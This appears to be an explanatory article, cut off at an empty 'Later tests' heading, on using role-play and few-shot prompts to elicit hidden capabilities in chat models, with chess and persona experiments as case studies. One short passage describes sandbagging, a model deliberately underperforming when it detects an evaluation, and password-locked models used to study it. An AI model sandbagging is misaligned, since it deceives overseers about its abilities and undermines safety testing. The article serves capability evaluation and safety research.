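# Role-play and few-shot demonstrations as ways to elicit hidden capabilities in chat models

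## What does it mean for a chat model to have a capability it does not show?

Chat models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes fail a task when a user asks plainly but succeed when the user asks in another way, such as by giving the model a character to play or putting a few worked examples before the question. A hidden (or latent) capability is an ability that a model has but does not show by default. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's best performance. Much of the interest in hidden capabilities comes from safety testing, because a test that misses a dangerous ability understates the risk, but they also appear in harmless tasks like grammar and chess.

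### From base model to chat model

Developers make a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. A base model continues text and has no fixed character, so if it is given half a blog post, it carries on more or less as that blogger would. It may not answer a bare question at all. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of "What's the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. If the user puts the label "User" before the question and "Assistant" after it, the model continues with the right answer. Its weights, the numbers that hold whatever it learnt in training, are the same in both cases, so it already had the answer when it didn't give it.

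Post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining, makes answering the model's normal behaviour. OpenAI showed how with InstructGPT in early 2022. According to Understanding AI, the company trained a base model on chat sessions written by people, hired 40 contractors to rank the model's responses, and then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push the model towards the responses they preferred. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the result as a model that plays one character, the "AI Assistant", out of the many its base model could play. A model's persona is the character whose words it is producing, and Anthropic has developed this idea into a theory of how assistants behave.

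A role-play prompt asks the model to answer as another character or within a stated scene. A few-shot prompt includes a small number of demonstrations, which are worked examples with their answers, and does not change the model's weights. Few-shot prompts date from the era of base models. Lambert explains in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that testers put three to eight or more examples before each question so that the model would continue the pattern. By early 2025 testers had switched to plain questions, and they now rarely give examples to a chat model.

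Here is one small task in all three forms. The sentence is wrong, because its subject is "list".

| Way of asking | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Plainly | Is this sentence correct? "The list of names are on the desk." |
| In a role | You are a newspaper copy editor. A reporter hands you this sentence: "The list of names are on the desk." Is it correct? |
| With two examples | "The dogs barks." Incorrect. "The box of pens is empty." Correct. "The list of names are on the desk." |

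A current chat model should manage any of these. But suppose a weaker one fails on the plain request and succeeds with the two examples. It may have known the rule all along, but that takes some work to establish.

### Can do, tends to do, does when asked

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI, lists the two separately and includes deception in both lists, as an ability to deceive and as a tendency to use abilities to deceive. Default performance, the score a model gets when someone asks plainly, depends on both what the model can do and what it is inclined to do with that particular request.

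Pinning down "can" is harder than it looks. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a formal definition: a model M has a capability if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where m scores the behaviour, the average E runs over a range of questions q and prompts p, and τ is a baseline that the model has to beat clearly. The result must also survive small changes of wording. This rules out flukes, but it makes the verdict depend on which prompts go into the average. With plain requests only, the weak model above lacks the capability; with worked examples included, it may have it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* deals with such cases by calling a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. That is the sense of "hidden" that matters here. It has the awkward feature that nobody can call a capability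 absent just because the prompts so far have failed.

Linguists have long made a similar distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker manages on a given occasion. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes a version for language models, in which competence lies in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text and performance is what it does when prompted. This is useful because testers can measure both, though it suits grammar better than tasks like writing software, where there is no single correct string.

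### The elicitation gap

The usual measure of a model's hidden capability is the elicitation gap, which is the best score among the prompts tried minus the default score. If a model scores 40% by default and 65% with the best of twelve prompts, the gap is 25 points. If a thirteenth prompt reaches 80%, the gap grows to 40 points. Trying more prompts can raise the gap but never lower it, so the measured gap is only a lower bound on the hidden capability. A gap of zero shows that the prompts tried did not help, but it does not show that the model has no hidden capability.

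Methods more intensive than prompting can also fail to reveal a capability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists giving models tools, choosing the best of several attempts, and having groups of models criticise each other. It cites gains comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training on chosen examples, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that even this can fail for mundane reasons. For instance, a model might do a task best with a strategy humans don't use, so training it to copy human demonstrations would keep it from performing at its best.

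Luck can also make the gap look too large. Lambert reports that when his team reran the same tests on the same models, scores on most reasoning-era benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 to 1.5 points. A tester who takes the best score from dozens of prompts will therefore count some of that noise as ability. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tuned their methods on 10 questions and scored them on 90 others.

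More seriously, the extra points may not have come from the model at all, and the lower bound holds only for gains that did. Lambert reports that in one environment of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness (the loop of prompts, tools and memory management around a model) and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. Lambert rightly treats this as an extreme case of how much the harness determines the score. But people who build a harness by hand for a single environment can build in some of their own understanding of it, so 97.1 points is a poor estimate of the capability Opus 4.6 had but did not show.

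### Why an ability may not show

Sometimes the request is in a form the model handles badly. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures this for grammar with an "inarticulate gap", the difference between a chat model's accuracy as measured from the probabilities it assigns to text and its accuracy when it answers questions about grammar. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the gap in the best-resourced languages falls from 47 percentage points at one billion parameters to 7 at 27 billion. The small model's probabilities therefore reflect a good deal of grammar that its answers do not. Across models and languages, the gap in a base model predicts the gap after post-training fairly well (a correlation of 0.603), which suggests that post-training is not the whole cause. Form can matter in other tasks too. Lambert cites a survey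 of prompting techniques for cases where a mismatched format took a model from 60% to near zero.

A different explanation is that the model is imitating a weak character. A base model predicts what a given author would write next, so if the author spells carelessly, a prediction with spelling mistakes is more accurate. A chat model inherits this mechanism. If its current persona resembles someone who is mediocre at a task, it may give mediocre answers even though it could give better ones. This might explain why ChatGPT's chess improved in 2023 with a change of prompt. The explanation is plausible given how these models work, but it needs measured cases before anyone should rely on it.

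Developers can also suppress knowledge by training a model not to show it. Casademunt and colleagues studied Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models that often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong. The models occasionally answer correctly when asked the same question repeatedly, which is good evidence that they still have the knowledge despite the censorship.

Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* classifies sandbagging as deception when a model detects an evaluation and does worse as a result. Unlike suppression, which affects a topic or skill no matter who asks about it, this kind of sandbagging is a response to being tested. Researchers mostly study sandbagging through password-locked models, trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password.

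A tester cannot tell from a low score which of these four cases applies, or whether the model simply lacks the capability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent capability and an absent one can start from identical default performance. Which case applies matters for the choice of prompt. Two examples may be enough to fix a misunderstanding about form, while a model that is underperforming on purpose could keep doing so in any role a tester gives it.

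### Revealing, teaching and leaking

The earlier demonstration, "The box of pens is empty. Correct.", shows the model that the tester wants a one-word verdict. If that was all the model lacked, the prompt revealed an ability it already had. But the sentence also illustrates the rule being tested, that the verb agrees with "box" and not with "pens". A model without the rule might learn it from this example, in which case the prompt taught the ability. Had the demonstration been "The list of names is on the desk. Correct.", the prompt would have leaked the answer. Role-play prompts can have the same problem. Asking the model to play a copy editor "who never lets a plural verb follow a singular subject" tells it the rule.

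The same dispute exists about training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between training that makes already reachable behaviour more likely and training that widens the range of behaviour a model can reach. It argues that knowing the training method is not enough to tell which has happened. Training on very good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own, and reinforcement learning can merely amplify what the base model already did.

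The number of examples also doesn't settle whether the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several acceptable replies, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", and that a single example can show which kind the questioner wants. A learner that starts with m equally likely readings of a task lacks log₂ m bits of information about the right one, which is three bits for eight readings. One example that fits only one reading supplies all of that information. A large improvement from one example is therefore expected if the model already had the skill and the prompt left the task ambiguous. The improvement doesn't prove this, since the example might have leaked other information.

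Testers have three main controls for telling these cases apart.

One way to test whether demonstrations reveal a capability rather than teach it is to use examples unrelated to the task. Casademunt and colleagues placed 16 truthful answers to general-knowledge questions in the prompt before asking about a censored topic. The censored model had written these answers itself, so they could not add knowledge from a better-informed model, yet truthfulness still rose. The researchers then found that random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also produced a notable rise. They suggest that most of the effect comes from filling the context with earlier conversation, which weakens the model's tendency to refuse. So the examples did not teach the model the facts it had withheld, and it may not have been imitating their honesty either.

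Another is to give examples with wrong answers. The reasoning behind it is clearest in Donoway and colleagues' work on fine-tuning. They define excess description length as

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on training example i before it has trained on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum measures how much the model absorbed that carries over to new cases. When the labels are random, nothing carries over, and the expected value is zero however long the training runs. By analogy, if a few-shot prompt still helps after the tester has shuffled its answers at random, the model cannot have learnt the rule from those answers. It may have picked up the format or the topic, which is much closer to revealing.

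The answers in this control should be random rather than all wrong, because in a task with two options, a model could learn the correct rule by reversing the wrong answers. If the benefit disappears, that doesn't show that the original examples taught the model the skill, because a model that imitates whoever seems to be writing may already have the skill and still follow a run of bad answers with another bad one.

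The third control is to score the model on facts that appear nowhere in the prompt. Casademunt and colleagues checked responses against more than 1,500 facts, such as that the "Tank Man" photograph is a symbol of the Tiananmen protests. None of their techniques used data on the censored topics, so they conclude that the facts must have come from the model. This is about the strongest evidence available for factual knowledge, although a model may occasionally guess correctly. The control works less well for skills such as grammar or chess, which can't be reduced to a list of facts to leave out of the prompt. Testers have to use new problems whose solutions are not in the examples, but the examples may still teach the model the skill.

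## How did a change of prompt make ChatGPT able to play chess?

Chess is the best-known example of a hidden capability in a chat model. Many funny videos in 2023 showed ChatGPT playing chess, all on the premise that it didn't know how and would confidently make illegal moves. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that the problem was the prompt.

### The grandmaster prompt

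The post used a prompt from a comment on Hacker News. It began "You are a chess grandmaster playing black", set the goal of winning as quickly as possible, and asked for the next move with no commentary. After that, every message from the user contained the whole game so far in algebraic notation, in which "Nf6" means that a knight moves to f6. In an ordinary conversation, the user sends one move at a time and the model chats back.

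The author published all six games he played with GPT-3.5, the older of the two models in ChatGPT. In three of them, he used the new prompt and had GPT-3.5 play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, at the weak settings that the website Lichess offers.

| Prompt | Opponent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The author | No legal move by move 8 |
| Conversation | Stockfish level 1 (about 850 Elo) | No legal move by move 14 |
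| Grandmaster | The author | ChatGPT gave checkmate on move 19 |
| Grandmaster | Stockfish level 1 (about 850 Elo) | ChatGPT gave checkmate on move 22 |
| Grandmaster | Stockfish level 2 (about 950 Elo) | Far ahead at move 33, ChatGPT tried to capture its own queen |
| Grandmaster | Stockfish level 3 (about 1050 Elo) | With material even at move 20, ChatGPT tried to move a rook through its own pawn |

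From these games the author put the model at roughly 1000 Elo, with legal play for the first 20 to 30 moves. Elo is a rating system that predicts results. A player rated R, facing an opponent rated R₀, should on average score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₀ − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 1000 should therefore score about 70% against one rated 850, and an equal opponent would score 50%, so one win over Stockfish level 1 says little about which of the two ChatGPT resembled. The ratings of the Stockfish levels are also very rough, as the author admits. The 1000 is a guess.

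The evidence on legal moves is better. In his own game with the new prompt, the author played a bizarre opening and deliberately bad moves to avoid positions the model could have memorised. ChatGPT still won with a checkmate that depended on at least six of its pieces. He concludes that it had "fully internalized the rules of chess", which is too strong because the model sometimes tries to capture its own queen. But it could clearly keep track of an unfamiliar position for a couple of dozen moves, which it had failed to do in conversation.

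GPT-4 gained much less from the prompt. The author remembered GPT-4 needing it some months earlier, but when he tried again without it, the model played legally for a long time and beat him in 24 moves while chatting. It then did not recognize that it had given checkmate, even when he asked for its next move.

A separate trial gave GPT-3.5 almost the same prompt and entered it in 19 games of 30-minute chess on Chess.com. It won 11, lost 6 and drew 2, finishing with a rating of 1402. Whenever the model proposed an illegal move, the person running the trial resigned for it, so illegal moves already lower the rating. One game lasted 61 moves without any. *LLM CHESS*, a 2025 benchmark by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, uses a standard formula for the error in such ratings. For 19 games against well-matched opponents, the formula gives a 95% range of roughly 160 points either way. Chess.com also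 has its own rating scale, so the 1402 and the 1000 don't necessarily disagree.

In that trial, the longer the game went on, the more often the model replied with a string of moves for both sides instead of one move. Once it wrote out ten moves ending in its own checkmate. GPT-4 did something similar at move 29 of one of the forum author's games. A model might do this if it were continuing a written record of a game rather than trying to win.

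### A model that only continues the record

On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a single piece of text and has no separate turns for a user and an assistant. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so it isn't strictly a base model, but people prompt it like one.

On the same day, Slatton (2023) reported that it played at around 1800 Elo. It beat Stockfish level 4, which he put at 1700, lost respectably to level 5, at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Slatton had earlier tried to get a GPT-4 bot to about 1000 Elo using long prompts, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, but it lost badly to an engine set to the shallowest possible search. He now thought that only the chat models had this problem.

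Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected the new model to Lichess and saw no invalid moves in at least a few thousand. His prompt was the start of a file in PGN (Portable Game Notation), the standard format for storing games, and contained no request. The file's header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players and gave their ratings as 2900 and 2800. After the header came the moves so far, and the model supplied the next one.

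Some readers were so surprised by the result that they suspected OpenAI of secretly passing the moves to a chess engine. Two of Carlini's tests make that unlikely. When he played the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on move two, the model replied with the same terrible move, as human players do when they are joking. He also kept the positions in a set of tactical puzzles but replaced the moves leading up to them with legal but absurd ones, and the model did only half as well. An engine chooses its moves from the current position, so this change would not have affected its play.

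The 1800 rating may also overstate the model's strength. A commenter on the forum post, rated in the 1900s, lost more blitz games than he won against the model when he played normally. But when he chose a solid but unconventional opening and kept the position closed, the model seemed no better than the chat version of GPT-3.5.

### The role or the record?

The grandmaster prompt changed several things at once. It gave the model a character, supplied the full game record at every turn and ruled out commentary. The forum post includes games with both the role and the record, and games with neither, but none with only one of them, so it doesn't show which change mattered. The poster guessed that the record was responsible for the improvement, because games in the training data were mostly unbroken lists of moves, with no remarks or change of speaker between them. Carlini wrote in a blog post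 that the famous names and high ratings in his header mattered "not that much", but he didn't test the prompt without them.

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) tested many prompts on the chat version of GPT-3.5, using positions from random points in about 6,000 human games, 500 engine games and 300 games by OpenAI's models. The basic prompt cast the model as a chess tutor, included an instruction to play at 2000 Elo, and gave the game as one block of moves. Removing the Elo instruction made very little difference.

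When the game record was split into chat turns, with each of White's moves a message from the user and each of Black's a reply from the assistant, the model made more illegal moves, and its legal moves were worse on average. One of these turn-by-turn prompts kept both the tutor role and the 2000 Elo rating. The study describes the turn-by-turn prompts as a group, so it's unclear how much worse the model played with that version, but the role and rating evidently didn't make up for splitting the record. This favours the forum author's guess.

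Small changes of wording also had large effects that were hard to predict. Repeating the instruction after the list of moves helped a great deal, but adding three sample outputs made the results much worse, possibly in part because one of them, "aRxd3#", isn't correct notation (the R for rook should come first). Among prompts that nearly always produced a recognisable chess move, the worst gave an illegal one a little over 25% of the time and the best about 5%. The completion model, given a PGN header and one unbroken record of the game, made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White.

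This evidence doesn't rule out the idea that the model imitates a player of a certain strength, because a list of moves is good evidence of who is playing. Carlini suggested that his absurd move orders might have led the model to play like a weak player, though he also thought they might simply have made it lose track of the board. The 2024 study found that GPT-3.5 was much better at finding the best move in games between players rated 1800 or more than in games between players below 1400. That is consistent with imitation, but the two sets contain different positions, and those in weak players' games may be harder for a model to follow. If the model is imitating a player, it seems to infer that player's strength more from the moves than from the word "grandmaster".

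### Fine-tuning in two formats

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* mainly tested whether the prompt format stops mattering after some training. If the chat model can already play, one might expect a little fine-tuning to teach it to apply that skill to any readable layout. The researchers used best-of-N fine-tuning, in which a model proposes several answers and trains on the best one, separately for the prompts with one block of moves and for the turn-by-turn prompts.

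After fine-tuning, the illegal-move rates of the five single-block versions converged, and these versions usually chose the same move in a given position. The turn-by-turn versions still made clearly more illegal moves. They also chose the same move as the fine-tuned single-block models less often than the single-block prompts had without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not made them play the same way. No fine-tuned version was as reliable as the completion model, which the researchers had not fine-tuned on chess.

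The gap was much less visible in the quality of the legal moves. The study measured quality by regret, which is how much worse off a move leaves the player than Stockfish's choice would. Even before fine-tuning, the best chat prompts showed no clear difference in average regret from the completion model. But regret could be compared only in positions where no version had played an illegal move, which excluded many of the hardest positions. The study establishes a lasting difference in how often the models made illegal moves, but the difference in playing strength is less certain.

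The researchers concluded that fine-tuning in one format gives little idea of what a model could do in another. This matters for safety tests because developers sometimes treat the score after fine-tuning as close to a model's limit. Commenters objected that the training might have been too weak. They asked how many examples the researchers had used, whether they had tried different learning rates, and whether they had repeated each run, since results can vary. They also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small add-on to the model (a LoRA adapter), and pointed out that an unfamiliar format might need more data. The post was originally called "Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation", and its present title makes a narrower claim.

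The objection has some second-hand support. On the blog of dynomight, a pseudonymous writer, a commenter understood a post by an OpenAI employee to say that about 100 fine-tuning examples had brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the completion model's level at chess. If so, the chat model already had nearly all of the skill, because 100 examples are far too few to teach chess to that standard. The 2024 study could then have gained more from fine-tuning than it did. This suggests that light fine-tuning can leave a bad format's handicap in place, but whether thorough fine-tuning would remove it is still an open question.

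### Repeating the moves first

In November 2024 Dynomight set 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. The range, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), ran from a small Llama model to GPT-3.5. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, by then more than a year old, played well. The forum discussion *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* lists the four explanations that Dynomight considered at first:

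- large base models can play chess and instruction training destroys the ability;
- OpenAI trained this one model on more chess;
- something in the design of particular models makes the difference;
- different kinds of training data compete with one another.

One reader pointed out that Dynomight had prompted even the base models with instructions, which is not how people normally use them.

A week later Dynomight had a different answer. As *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises it, presenting the task as a chat makes the moves much worse, but a suitable prompt can reverse most of the decline. Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One of the two most helpful changes was to put three worked examples in the prompt, each with a valid chess position as input and the expected output. The other, which Dynomight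 called "regurgitation", was to have the model repeat all the earlier moves before giving its own.

If the game so far is "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", a chat model would normally reply "Nc6". With the second technique, it repeats the game before adding its move, so it replies "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". The new move then comes at the end of a game record, as it would in a PGN file, rather than alone at the start of an assistant's message. This returns the model to a familiar format, and the only drawback for the user is a slightly longer wait.

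Willison gives another explanation of why it works, that writing out the moves helps the model reconstruct the board. The forum author had similarly wondered in 2023 whether repeating the full record gave GPT-3.5 more text over which to store intermediate positions. A tester could separate the two explanations by having the model describe the game move by move in plain English before it answers. This would give it as much room to work out the position, but not the familiar format.

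The three examples can hardly have taught GPT-4o to play, because nobody could learn how the pieces move from three positions. They show what a reply should look like, and perhaps that the replies should be good. Most of the improvement must come from chess that the model had already learnt. Even with both techniques switched on, GPT-4o was still slightly weaker than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and lost to it in a recorded game from these experiments (Lichess, 2024).

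### What the training data explains

A paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, which Willison quotes, states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN and that OpenAI kept only games with players rated 1800 or higher. This helps explain several of the earlier results, because a prompt cannot bring out an ability that the model did not acquire in training. Claude and Llama 2 could not play legally with or without the grandmaster prompt when the forum author tried them in 2023, and as late as November 2024 Willison knew of no model from a company other than OpenAI with any talent for chess.

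The choice of training data may also explain why GPT-3.5 did badly with other descriptions of the board. When the forum author had it keep track of the game in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), it made its first illegal move on move 7, even though FEN gives the position of every piece in one line and should be easier to use than a list of moves. He thought the training data contained too little FEN for the model to use it reliably.

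The filter could also explain why the stated ratings made little difference. If nearly every game record in a model's training data was between good players, then a game record in the prompt is enough to elicit good moves, and adding "2000 Elo" changes little. This is an inference, and the paper describes GPT-4's data, not GPT-3.5's. If it is right, a role could matter more in subjects where the training text is of mixed quality.

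Some people offer training data as an alternative to the hidden-capability explanation, and it could explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays better than the chat model. If OpenAI gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct extra chess games that the chat model never saw, then its 1800 Elo rating is no evidence of what the chat model can do. But training data can't explain why the same chat model plays legally with one prompt and not with another, since the data are the same in both cases. That difference comes from the prompt format, though the skill itself comes from the data.

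### Chess in 2025 and 2026

Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models in 2025, and most could not reliably beat an opponent that chose its moves at random. Models without step-by-step reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, while reasoning models won 45.4%. About 72% of the non-reasoning models' games ended because the model failed to follow the instructions for making a move. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached 758 Elo against a chess engine.

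These scores depend heavily on the set-up. The benchmark starts a new conversation for every move and gives no history of the game. The model has to ask for a picture of the board or a list of legal moves, and then submit its move as a pair of squares, such as "e2e4". A model that learnt chess from game records is therefore without the game history that had helped in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o won 3.3% of its games against the random player and drew 90%, a few months after Dynomight had got it to play nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

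Format also affected some of the reasoning models. When the researchers automatically gave o4-mini, on its low setting, the board and the legal moves, so it only had to choose a move, its score against the random player rose by over 20%. Describing the board in FEN raised its score by over 15%, to 95%. Grok 3 Mini also gained from the simpler procedure, but did about the same however the board was represented. In *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, Saplin recalls that his first simple prompts never led to a completed game and that longer ones didn't help.

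By late 2026 the best models were much stronger. In mid-November, ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* placed a version of Google's Gemini 4 first among language models at 2243, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Some of these ratings are based on few games. Gemini's is based on 13 and has a 95% range of 2038 to 2449. Lichess ratings also run higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation. The benchmark estimates Gemini's FIDE rating at about 2132.

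The table still lists the old completion model, rated 1643 after 118 games, and no language model released before November 2025 ranks above it. The chat version of GPT-3.5 is at the bottom with −500 (the scale has no floor), while a program that moves at random is rated 400. Only 48% of the chat model's first attempts at a move were legal. Anyone who saw only this table would conclude that chat GPT-3.5 knew nothing about chess, although a similar model had played competitively against humans on Chess.com with the grandmaster prompt.

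For newer models, reasoning before the move makes a larger difference than any change of prompt that has been measured on them. These are ratings from the same table:

| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 1866 (medium) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 | 1010 (high) |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 | 1072 (high) |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 378 to 523, depending on the setting |

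More reasoning isn't always better, as GPT-5.5 did best on its low setting. Part of the gain from reasoning may have the same source as Dynomight's, since a reasoning model can write out the game or the board before it chooses a move, without being told to.

It is harder to say whether the prompt's format still matters for the strongest models. ChessBenchLLM warns that results may vary with it, but gives the models the position in FEN, a drawing of the board and the list of moves all together, so its ratings can't be used to separate their effects. A different leaderboard ranks continuation and reasoning separately. According to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, the leaders in April 2026 had similar ratings, 1810 and 1869 Elo, but were two different versions of Gemini. Settling the question would take the test that was also missing in 2023, in which the same model plays the same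 opponents and only the prompt changes.

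## Does asking a model to play an expert make it more capable?

The grandmaster prompt gave ChatGPT both a role and a full record of the game, so we can't tell from the chess games what the role did. The effect of a role is easier to isolate on word problems and exam questions, because a tester can add a role without changing the question. Researchers who did this have reported both very large gains and no gain. Much of the disagreement comes from other changes made along with the role.

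### The maths teacher prompt

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, ran the best-known experiment in favour of roles, which they first released in 2023. They used a version of GPT-3.5 from the middle of that year and proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote a message that set a role suited to the task. For arithmetic, the model was "an excellent math teacher" and the user was one of the students.
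2. They collected several replies to this message and kept the one that seemed most immersed in the role.
3. They placed the message and the chosen reply before every question, so that the model continued a conversation in which it had already accepted the role.

They compared this with asking the question plainly and with adding "Let's think step by step", a well-known prompt that makes a model write out its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each of the twelve benchmarks. The last column shows whether GPT-3.5 already wrote out its reasoning when asked plainly.

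| Benchmark | Plain | "Step by step" | Role | Working by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 | No |
| Coin Flip | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 | No |
| Shuffled Objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 | No |
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 | Yes |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 | Yes |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 | Yes |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 88.6 | 86.6 | 91.1 | Yes |
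| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 | Yes |
| Date Understanding | 67.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 | Yes |
| StrategyQA | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 | Yes |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 98.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 | Yes |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 | Yes |

GPT-3.5 scored higher with the role than with the plain question on ten of the twelve tasks. But the average gain was 41 points on the three tasks where it normally answered without writing out its working, and only 3 points on the other nine.

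Kong and colleagues attribute this to the role acting as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning. In the Last Letter task, the model has to join the last letters of several words. Without a role, it answered "saznln" for "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian". When asked to play a teacher, it listed each word with its last letter and gave the correct answer, "sann".

If that is how the role works, explicitly asking for steps should have much the same effect, and on those three tasks it did. "Step by step" was far behind the role on Last Letter but ahead of it on the other two. The researchers emphasize the role's lead on nine of the twelve benchmarks, and conclude that the role produces better reasoning as well as more of it. That lead shrank when they sampled ten answers per question and took the most common. On Last Letter it fell from 31 points to about 3, and on AQuA from 10 to 3. On Shuffled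 Objects, "step by step" moved almost 17 points ahead.

### What else was in the prompt

The role prompts also contained instructions. For Shuffled Objects, in which people swap belongings, the model played a recorder who would "fully record the whole process". That phrase is a request to show the working. The Last Letter prompt and the reply the researchers chose to go with it both described the task.

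They did check whether the extra length was responsible. Last Letter accuracy was 60.8% with the role message alone and 84.2% with the chosen reply. When generic friendly replies replaced the chosen one, accuracy was between 69% and 76%. So an exchange that said nothing about the role produced between a third and two-thirds of the rise, much as unrelated chat made Casademunt and colleagues' censored model more truthful. The rest may have come from immersion in the role, or from the reply describing the task a second time.

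On AQuA, simply telling the model it was a maths teacher raised its accuracy to 57.1%, 3.6 points higher than asking the question alone. The published 63.8% is the best result from four increasingly elaborate prompts, all scored on the same 254 questions, so luck probably accounts for some of it.

Kong and colleagues also tried roles with no connection to mathematics. A mathematician scored 60.2% on AQuA, and a police officer and a farmer each scored 59.8%, which is a difference of one question. Whatever helped the police officer with algebra, it wasn't expertise. (A doctor and a writer did somewhat worse, at about 56%.)

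### Experts, toddlers and stereotypes

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) used shorter prompts, such as "If you were a 4 year old", on three tasks. Its main model was Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model.

The first was a gambling game with two slot machines, in which the model played as people of different ages. Its winnings rose with the persona's age up to 20 and then levelled off.

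They then tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It scored highest when playing an expert in the subject of the question, and higher as an expert in a related subject than as an expert in an unrelated one.

The last task was to describe kinds of birds and cars. The researchers removed the names from ChatGPT's descriptions and used an image-recognition model to match the descriptions to photographs. The image-recognition model identified about 4% of the cars when ChatGPT played a two-year-old, compared with 54.9% when it played a 20-year-old. The descriptions were also about twice as useful when ChatGPT played the relevant expert, an ornithologist for birds or a mechanic for cars, as when it played the other expert.

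Changing only the persona's race or gender also affected the results. Vicuna described cars better as a black person and birds better as a white person, while ChatGPT described both better as a white person. Vicuna described birds better as a woman, and ChatGPT described cars better as a man. None of these roles includes any expertise in cars or birds. The differences probably come from stereotypes in the training text, and a tester who adds a role to elicit an ability may elicit those stereotypes too.

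The experiment cannot show that expert roles raise performance above the default, because it had no condition without a persona. Its "neutral" condition was an average over four personas, including "average student". The expert personas may have improved the model's performance, or the other personas may have worsened it by having the model play people who know less. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of several early studies.

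### 162 roles and no winner

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) included the missing comparison in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested 162 roles (112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or boss) on 2,410 MMLU questions, and a later version of the study covers nine open models. Some prompts told the model that it had the role, and others that it was talking to someone who did.

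None of the roles significantly improved accuracy over a prompt with no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Matching the role to the field of the question, such as a lawyer for law, raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points compared with a role from another field. Telling the model it was talking to a person in a given role worked slightly better than telling it that it was that person, which is odd if roles help by turning the model into an expert.

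There was still some sign of hidden capability. When the researchers chose a role for each question after seeing which roles had answered it correctly, the overall score was much higher than with no role. They then tried to choose the role without seeing the answer. One method picked the role whose prompt was most similar to the question. Another used a classifier to identify the question's field, which it did correctly 78% of the time, and then picked the best role for that field. Most of the methods barely beat choosing a role at random, and on Qwen2.5 they did worse than random.

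The high combined score is poor evidence of ability because, with four options and 162 attempts at each question, some of the right answers will be luck.

### Later tests

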